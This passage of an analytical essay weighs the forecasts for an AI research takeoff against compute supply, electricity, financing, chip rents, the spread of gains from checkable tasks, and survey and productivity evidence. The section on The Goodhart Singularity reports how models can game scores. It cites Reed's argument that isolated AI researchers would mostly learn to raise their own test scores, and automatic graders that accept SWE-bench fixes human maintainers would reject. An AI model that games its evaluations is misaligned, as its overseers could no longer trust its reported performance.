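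If AI chips took over the other 88 percent of advanced processor production, their output could rise about eightfold without a new factory. Each chip's performance improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so sustaining the recent growth in total computing power requires roughly 1.6 times as many chips every year. At that rate, AI would use all of this capacity in nearly five years, by about 2030, or sooner if each new chip uses more silicon. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) also gives about 2030 as the conventional estimate of when AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. It cites a forecast that AI will take 69 percent of the main type of computer memory as early as 2027.

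### Sales, stock and agents

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 30 months and 16-fold in three years. In 2023, the computing power sold grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

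The installed stock of chips, meaning all the chips already running, keeps growing even when quarterly sales don't. Suppose sales have doubled every nine months for years and then stay at the last quarter's level. If no chips wore out, the stock would still grow by about 80 percent in the next year and 45 percent in the year after. A lab that begins automated research during a slump in chip sales would still see the world's computing power rise for some time.

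Nobody directly counts the chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up deliveries, without subtracting retired chips or any that may still be waiting for a data center. By this measure, the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period. An agent often works with a long record of what it has read and done, and it writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip fetches a lot of data from memory, so it spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating. The index behind the 4.6 figure, introduced in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw calculation. Recent chips have improved a great deal in those respects.

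At 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold rise takes about 18 months. But if a lab kept dividing its chips in the same way, its agents would multiply faster than the raw computing power for their experiments, leaving each agent with about 43 percent less after a year. This decline is the problem in the compute forecast, and the newest chips make it slightly worse.

### The speed a takeoff would need

In Davidson and Houlden's central scenario, software alone brings more than three years of progress in under a year. That requires about twelve doublings, by the rough count used earlier. A year of growth in the world's chip supply would add only one and a third doublings, and almost all the rest would have to come from better software.

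A single lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has roughly tripled each year. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year, so a fourfold rise in spending could buy up to six times as much computing power, or 2.6 doublings. Higher compute rental prices in 2026 probably made the real gain smaller. Even 2.6 doublings would be less than a quarter of what the scenario requires.

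A lab's computing power can't grow faster than the world's total for long. If a lab with a tenth of the world's computing power quadrupled its computing power each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every chip in the world after about five years. Well before then, it would have to outbid hospitals, banks and its rivals for chips they badly wanted.

Construction times also limit how much a takeoff could speed up its own chip supply. If AI took over a lab's research in mid-2027 and the lab ordered a gigawatt data center the same day, the data center would open around mid-2029. Most of the computing power available in those two years would come from projects already under way. This supports the compute forecast against a takeoff driven by new hardware, but the lab's stock of chips would still grow as those projects were finished. At the current rate of growth, the world's chip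 sales would be more than six times as high in mid-2029 as in mid-2027.

### Electricity and borrowed money

That rate may not last. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*), up from about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA cites slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

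The projection allows a rough check on chip growth. If three quarters of the increase went to AI, AI facilities would draw an average of 44 more gigawatts. If they averaged 10 to 20 gigawatts in 2025, their power use would rise roughly three- to fivefold by 2030. Leading chips also do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, or 5.4 times as much after five years. Together, these gains would allow roughly 17 to 29 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2025, while doubling every nine months would give about 100 times as much.

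So either chip growth will slow considerably, or AI will use more electricity than the IEA expects. Companies could exceed the projection by building their own power plants. A 17-fold rise would still be large, and most of the gap would open near the end of the decade. The power shortage is therefore a better argument against a takeoff that relies on chips from 2029 and 2030 than against one that starts in 2027.

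Money could run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would have to cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or using up savings. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the Bank describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Such financing makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Critics of financialized AI investment have also objected to these circular deals.

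Some lenders already demand higher interest for the risk. CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, pays 7 percent on most of its debt because its customers have good credit. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. On $10 billion of borrowing, the higher rate would raise annual interest from $700 million to at least $1.5 billion.

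High chip rents let cloud companies afford expensive loans. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, estimates that these companies recover their investment in chips in about nine months. At those rents, a chip that stayed useful for four years would bring in more than five times its cost. But if supply caught up and rents fell by 80 percent, the rent would barely cover the chip's purchase price, leaving almost nothing for interest or electricity. Rents that low would probably lead lenders to stop funding new data centers, which would slow the growth in computing power.

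### Rents up, token prices down

If compute is as scarce as the compute forecast implies, users should bid up its price. But the digitalization forecast depends on cheap information processing, so anyone who accepts both forecasts has to explain how both can be true.

Rising chip rents in 2026 suggested that computing power was scarce. Older chips usually get cheaper as better ones arrive, but the hourly rent for an H100, released in 2022, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 on one-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 percent in 60 days. According to the data firm Ornn, the rent for one Blackwell chip, the B200, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December. Another index showed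 a smaller rise.

Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell over the same year. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped even faster over the past few years. Epoch AI finds that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

Chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions because the cost of a token is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour. SemiAnalysis reports that a Blackwell chip can now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the previous generation could a year earlier. Even if the newer chip rents for four times as much, each token costs almost 90 percent less. A smaller model that does the same job with a tenth of the computation would cut the cost by another factor of ten.

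List prices make AI look more plentiful than it is, because AI companies have rationed it. Sevilla notes that Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Second Thoughts describes providers tightening limits and replacing flat fees with charges for usage. Tunguz attributes outages at Anthropic and canceled products at OpenAI to the same shortage of computing power. A subscriber who pays the same fee but gets half as much use is paying twice as much per token, but an index of token prices would not show the increase.

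The best and newest models haven't become cheap either. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites its writer's own subscriptions to Anthropic and OpenAI, which cost $200 a month each, and predicts that the same abilities will cost $20 a month within a year. The writer still expects to be spending more by then, because he will want whatever is newest.

Sevilla estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while several rough measures of demand are growing about tenfold. If both trends continued at constant prices, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year. Prices for large models would then have to rise, or customers would have to move to smaller ones. Sevilla expects some of each, with large models used for work that justifies the expense, such as coding.

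### Which tasks stay cheap

Scarcity affects some tasks much more than others. Sevilla estimates that the 3.4 million most advanced Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they ran a large open model. The high figure is for short requests, with about 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, and the low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens to read, which are more like an agent's work.

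The table shows the cost of chip time for one task, based on these estimates and assuming that the chip is always busy. It leaves out the provider's profit and other costs. The agent takes 50 steps, within the range of 20 to 100 that Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives for such tasks.

| Task | Tasks per chip per hour | Cost at $9 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a short file and write a summary | 21,000 | 0.04 cents | 0.4 cents |
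| One agent step with a long record | 530 | 1.7 cents | 17 cents |
| An agent task of 50 such steps | 11 | 85 cents | $8.50 |

If each of the clinic's 8,000 patient files fit in one request, reading them all would cost about $3.40 in chip time at current rents. A tenfold rise in rents would bring that to $34, far less than a nurse's wages for the same work. The clinic could easily outbid an AI lab for the few minutes of chip time it needs.

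The lender with the $2,000 invoice is in a weaker position, because the $7 it spends on agents would cover about eight tasks at $9 an hour but not even one at $90. Providers can reduce these costs by storing what an agent has already read instead of processing it again at every step. Even so, a severe chip shortage would hurt the growth of small trades well before it hurt the reading and sorting of records, so the forecast is safer for digitalization than for financialization.

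A task gets cheaper as long as the chip time it needs falls faster than chip rents rise. In the autumn of 2026, the B200's rent was rising fast enough to nearly quadruple in a year. If rents kept rising at that rate for a year, and better chips and software cut the chip time for a task tenfold over the same period, the task would still cost about 60 percent less. Without those improvements, it would cost nearly four times as much.

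Frontier research gets no such relief if each new model needs larger experiments than the last. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar improves by only 50% a year, so experiments that keep pace with those models get more expensive even when chip rents are flat. Experiments also use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

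### A split market and its limits

By late 2026, prices for small and large clusters of chips seemed to be moving in opposite directions. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that contract rents for Nvidia's top chips fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, replied that the drop mainly affected clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that didn't need fast connections, and that large clusters with fast connections were still getting much more expensive.

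Both forecasts could be right if computing power is scarce for training frontier models but cheap for routine work. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of closely linked chips, while a model that reads invoices can run on a few. SpaceX wanted to rent chips elsewhere to answer users of its Grok model, so that it could use its entire share of Colossus 2, its largest data center, for training. But Musk was both a buyer and a seller of compute, so his account is not neutral evidence.

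SpaceX's own price cuts fit his account less well. It cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so the cut may only have removed a surcharge on small customers. According to the same report, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering for 2027 at about 23 percent below the going rate.

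The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports, citing brokers, that some startups were quietly trying to rent out chips as well. But much of the easing came from new supply. For most of 2026, large labs and cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter rentals. Then Nvidia's partners began adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to three gigawatts. New American export rules also put about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting back on the market. One month of falling rents under these conditions is weak evidence that the shortage is over.

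Prices in the two parts of the market also can't diverge indefinitely. If small clusters became much cheaper, labs would serve more of their customers from them and free their large clusters for training, as SpaceX wanted to do. Researchers could also run more of the experiments that need only dozens or hundreds of chips. Both changes would ease the shortage at the frontier, but how much depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments.

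Software raises a harder problem for anyone who holds both forecasts. Hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year, while *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the cost of a given ability falls about tenfold. Most of that fall must therefore come from better software and smaller models, which also make AI researchers cheaper to run. A skeptic who expects rapid efficiency gains to bring AI to every clinic has to accept that the same gains will give labs many more AI researchers. The skeptic can still argue that last year's abilities are enough for a clinic, while a lab has to test its ideas on models nearly as capable as next year's. But if tests on cheap models are good enough, falling prices would also help bring about a rapid takeoff.

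## Do gains in checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Even if AI researchers become very cheap, they can cause a takeoff only if their discoveries make AI better at more than research. In 2026, AI made its most striking gains in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If those gains don't carry over to other work, labs could have superhuman programmers and mathematicians while most of the economy still adopts AI slowly, as predicted in the digitalization forecast. But a fast takeoff in the lab could soon make that forecast obsolete if the gains spread to management, medicine and sales.

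### Why checkable work improves first

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For code, the program can run tests. For mathematics, it can compare the answer with a known one or run the proof through a proof checker. These checks take little time or money, so a model can practice an enormous number of times. Nobody can score a plan to reorganize a clinic that way, because the clinic would have to follow the plan for a year, and even then the result might be due to a mild flu season.

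Checking also helps once the model is in use. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, it has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. A user with a checker can run all 30 and keep an answer that passes. Without a checker, the user has to work out which three or so of the 30 answers are right.

AI research includes both kinds of work. New network designs, for example, are expensive to check, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that such work could slow progress even as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient would cut the total compute by 45 percent, and eliminating that step's compute entirely would cut the total by only 50 percent.

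### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. This feedback loop could therefore sustain itself even if AI got no better at running a business.

Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones if the amount that each improvement in algorithms adds to broad capabilities shrinks fast enough. Suppose that every tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 60 percent faster, but halves how much a further 1 percent gain in efficiency adds to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities would then grow 20 percent more slowly after each tenfold rise, because 1.6 × 0.5 is 0.8. If the amount added fell by only a quarter each time, broad capabilities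 would accelerate too, because 1.6 × 0.75 is 1.2.

Gains in checkable tasks might not fully carry over to other work, because that work needs data that better algorithms can't supply. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, so AI may surpass human researchers at improving algorithms long before it surpasses managers at managing. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials while fields with less clearly defined problems barely sped up.

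They admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include most programming, which matters to nearly every large business. Narrow progress could also become broad, for instance if an AI trying to raise benchmark scores discovered how to make models learn from a few examples while in use.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that gains in checkable tasks won't carry over to other work unless AI is widely used in the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he thinks a data center full of AI researchers, cut off from the economy, would mostly learn to raise its own test scores.

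Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practice and don't draw on a single general intelligence. He cites Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's startup, which describes making practice environments for models by having one engineer spend a week on one failure observed in a leading model. For most jobs, Reed argues, the internet contains writing about the work but no record of anyone doing it. Programmers leave behind their code, but "there is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding). As a small-scale example, he gives the board game Dominion. Plenty of strategy advice is online, and Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it.

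Reed argues that even algorithms that learn more from less data won't help where there are no data at all. AI researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but he doubts they could tell whether their simulation of an unfamiliar job was any good. Scores can mislead even in programming, where he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Markets are harder still, because what people will pay for a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet. Reed compares this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can know what a market reveals.

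The reply that AI could learn on the job is harder to answer. People often do well in jobs they have never practiced, so AI researchers might only need to find a good general method of learning. Reed asks how they would recognize one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But a varied set doesn't have to include every job. Patel has suggested measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. A lab could also leave whole subjects out of a model's training, then see how fast it learned them. If a method worked on a hundred unrelated subjects, it would be surprising if it failed on most of the next hundred.

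Real labs aren't cut off from the economy either. They can learn how their models perform at real work from customers who agree to share their data. Reed accepts this route to superintelligence, and suggests that labs might take over one industry after another, or build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras. His argument then becomes a claim about speed, that broad abilities improve only as fast as labs can collect results from the world.

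The speed of feedback varies a lot between jobs. A company learns within days whether a sales email worked, but may wait years for the result of a drug trial. Reed's argument is therefore more convincing for medicine or corporate strategy than for marketing.

### The mathematics and computer science of 2026

Mathematics fits both Reed's argument and the case for a takeoff, because mathematicians publish their proofs and a computer can check a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI organized the results into 372 groups, each containing a solution or some progress. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to *OpenAI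 Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion," according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

The model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of the problems. That is remarkable for research mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only some compute and a reader can discard it. The same success rate would be useless for choosing which managers to promote, because the company might not discover its mistakes for years.

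Checking takes some effort even in mathematics. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked proofs, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with code a computer could check. Mathematicians have to read the others or translate them into such code. The news site Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

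Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true," and the task is to decide whether all of them can hold at once. Trying every combination of true and false values for *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the hypothesis was that any method's running time must still grow exponentially with *n*. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis.

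The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

These results show that AI can make large discoveries by reasoning, without physical experiments. They also make it more plausible that AI training could be much more efficient, since experts had missed a better algorithm for a problem they had studied for decades. But an algorithm that is better in theory can be useless in practice. The 3-SAT result is about how running time grows on very large problems, and it doesn't guarantee a faster program for problems of ordinary size.

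The results don't settle whether AI research needs large training experiments. A proof about 3-SAT covers problems of every size, including sizes no computer will ever handle. But labs have no theorem for predicting whether a training method that works on a model with 30 million parameters will also work on one with a trillion, so they have to train the large model or extend the trend from smaller ones.

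Those tests take far more compute than a few hours of thinking. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists a sample task on training language models that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, one run would cost about $43,000, and the largest model trained in it would have only about 2.5 billion parameters. If ChatGPT Pro used 100 chips for three hours on each mathematical result, which is only a guess, one training run would take about 60 times as much compute as one result. Better reasoning might let a lab skip many such runs, but we can't tell how many from OpenAI's results, because its model needed hardly any experiments.

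### Tests of open-ended research

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for chips, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

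The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the authors' own but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

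Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the scores were very low, and the agents' own AI reviews had found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Repeating one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

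Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that poor judgment about research could slow the feedback loop even if AI became extremely good at checkable work, because the open-ended part would limit the overall pace. But they acknowledge that labs might not need open-ended research to automate the rest. They expect AI to keep making existing systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

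Kirgis and colleagues ran their study only once for each setup, so it can't show that the gap is growing. Newer models have also come out since, and one of them, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat human experts at choosing experiments on small problems, most of which had a clear score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

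A clear score isn't always enough, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models being tested could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, so this result could be far from typical.

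Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes another test, which gave five models 25 machine learning research challenges. The models had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

Owen and Bye's result is a problem for forecasts of a narrow acceleration, because finding better training techniques is part of the loop expected to accelerate. AI has found original proofs in mathematics, so it seems capable of some originality. The difference may be that a model working on a proof can reject hundreds of ideas by thinking them through, while an agent looking for better training methods has to pay for chips to test its ideas. If so, the forecast that compute will limit takeoff is right about an important part of AI research, and better judgment about which experiments to run would be especially valuable.

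Agents have done better at some messy work outside research. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which daily.dev summarizes, an agent built a breathing exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store almost by itself. It made two errors and cost about $1,000. The task tested more than coding, since publishing an app involves forms, accounts and a review by Apple. But the goal was clear, and the agent could see whether it had succeeded.

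In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both sides of the debate agreed that high benchmark scores don't mean AI can automate real work. They expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrived first. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI could beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so the two sides may no longer agree on when those failures will end.

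## What adoption and productivity data show

The digitalization forecast is about what firms and workers do with AI, which benchmarks can't measure. Government agencies, central banks and economists have surveyed firms and workers and looked for AI's effects in records of hiring, pay and output.

### How many firms use AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys of AI adoption at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau asked firms and found about 18 percent adoption, the Real-Time Population Survey asked workers whether they used generative AI for their jobs and found about 41 percent, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives and found about 78 percent. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 employees. The Atlanta Fed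 weights firms by headcount, so one executive who reports any use of AI at a large company adds its whole workforce to the total.

Weighting explains only part of the gap. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the share rose from 18 to 32 percent, still less than half of 78 percent. The questions also differ. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics and image processing, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them.

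The Census survey is best for tracking change because the bureau repeats it every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029.

Earlier figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services." About 10 percent of firms said yes in late 2025, up from 3.7 percent two years before. The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. As Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, an executive order now requires it to ask about "Super Intelligence," which here means AI of any kind. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have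 made little difference.

Firms have predicted their own adoption well. In the winter of 2025–26, their plans implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months. By late July, the actual share was 21.8 percent.

### How much they use it

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of executives, covers nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69 percent of the firms used at least one of the AI technologies listed in the survey. Text generation was the most common, at 41 percent. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

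Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI had affected their firm's employment and productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. More than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported none on productivity. To calculate an average, the economists counted changes of up to 5 percent as 2.5 percent and larger ones as 7.5 percent. By this rough method, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over the three years.

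The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.3 percent. The executives' past forecasts of their own sales and employment have been fairly accurate, but those forecasts were about businesses they knew well, whereas AI changes every few months. They also answered before most of the advances of 2026.

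Workers use AI more than the firm counts suggest. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026. The average user spent about as many hours a week on it as in late 2024, so use at work grew because more people started using it. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow."

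Hours are becoming a poor measure of AI use, however. Someone who spends two minutes giving an agent a task and checks the result after lunch may have handed over half a day's work, most of which the survey would miss.

### Software, finance and the receptionist

Software and finance lead in AI adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI in May 2026, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share had reached 50 to 60 percent the previous winter.

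By early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national share despite the sector's regulation. Nursing homes were about half as likely to use it as doctors' offices and other outpatient care providers. The Census question doesn't distinguish a clinic that uses AI to transcribe doctors' notes from one that lets AI choose treatments, so these figures don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that doctors will keep making the decisions.

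Bick and colleagues ran four surveys of about 5,000 people each. They showed employed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. About 81 percent of computer programmers and 80 percent of personal financial advisers used AI at work. The most common uses included reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, and AI helped 61 percent of the people who did each of these tasks. For every task, fewer than 70 percent of the people who did it used AI, so many people did nearly the same work without it.

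Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks used AI. This fits poorly with the digitalization forecast, because cheap information processing should matter most in office work full of forms and records. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have modest technical skills, and that privacy and compliance rules may limit their use of AI. But a survey of workers can also miss clerical automation, because a company that uses AI to answer its phones may no longer employ receptionists who could report it.

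AI companies' records show use more concentrated in certain kinds of work. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026, computer and mathematical work accounts for about 30 percent of Claude's use, compared with 4 percent of American jobs. Claude is popular with programmers, so its records are a weaker guide to how other people use AI. Sorting conversations by task is also unreliable when the software has no information about the user's job. Bick and colleagues note that one study classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4 percent of workers. The software would probably have put a lawyer's contract edits in that category.

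The Anthropic report better shows how much work people hand over. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task, and the rest from differences in what they made.

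### What trials and payroll records show

The best evidence that AI raises output comes from trials of particular tasks, most of them with models that are now obsolete. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave a random half of about 450 professionals access to ChatGPT for short writing assignments. Those with access took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a software company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare staff who already had it with staff who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 percent.

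Results vary more when people choose what to use AI for. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* describes a trial in which entrepreneurs randomly chosen from a group of 640 in Kenya received an AI business mentor that ran on GPT-4. The average effect was zero. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained more than 15 percent in revenue, while those who had been struggling lost about 8 percent. Both groups got advice of similar quality, but the struggling owners asked about harder and vaguer problems. In METR's trials with software developers, tasks at first took longer with AI and later perhaps took less time, which is another reason not to extend the early writing results to all work.

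Even large productivity gains on single tasks can add little to the productivity of the whole economy. Bick and colleagues calculate the total gain by multiplying three numbers for each task and adding up the results: the task's share of all work, the share of people doing it who use AI, and how much AI helps them. A task adds nothing if nobody uses AI for it, however well AI can do it. If writing reports were 5 percent of all work, 60 percent of the people writing them used AI, and it made them 30 percent more productive, the economy's productivity would rise by 0.9 percent.

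The evidence on jobs is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to government records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment through 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the drop, but a slump in hiring junior programmers for reasons other than AI could.

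These two findings can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a tenth of an occupation, a 16 percent drop in their numbers would reduce its total employment by only 1.6 percent. The British executives in *Firm Data on AI* also expected about two thirds of their AI-related job reductions to come from hiring fewer people, which would affect young workers most.

Freelancers felt the effects sooner because customers can cut back on freelance work without laying anyone off. One study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24 percent.

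*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites Census responses from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it, and 2.0 percent said it had decreased it. But Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more of their functions, or investing more in changing their operations, were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. After accounting for these factors, they found no clear link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. If this pattern holds, job losses will be more closely tied to reorganization than to the number of workers using chatbots.

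### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hours worked didn't change, so all of the growth came from higher output.

Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the full year to that quarter. An annual rate of 4.9 percent means a rise of about 1.2 percent within the quarter, so the other three quarters together added only about another 1.2 percent. The bureau had first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.6 percent, and a single revision raised it by 1.3 percentage points, more than many people would expect AI to add to productivity growth.

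The longer averages leave room for disagreement about AI's part.

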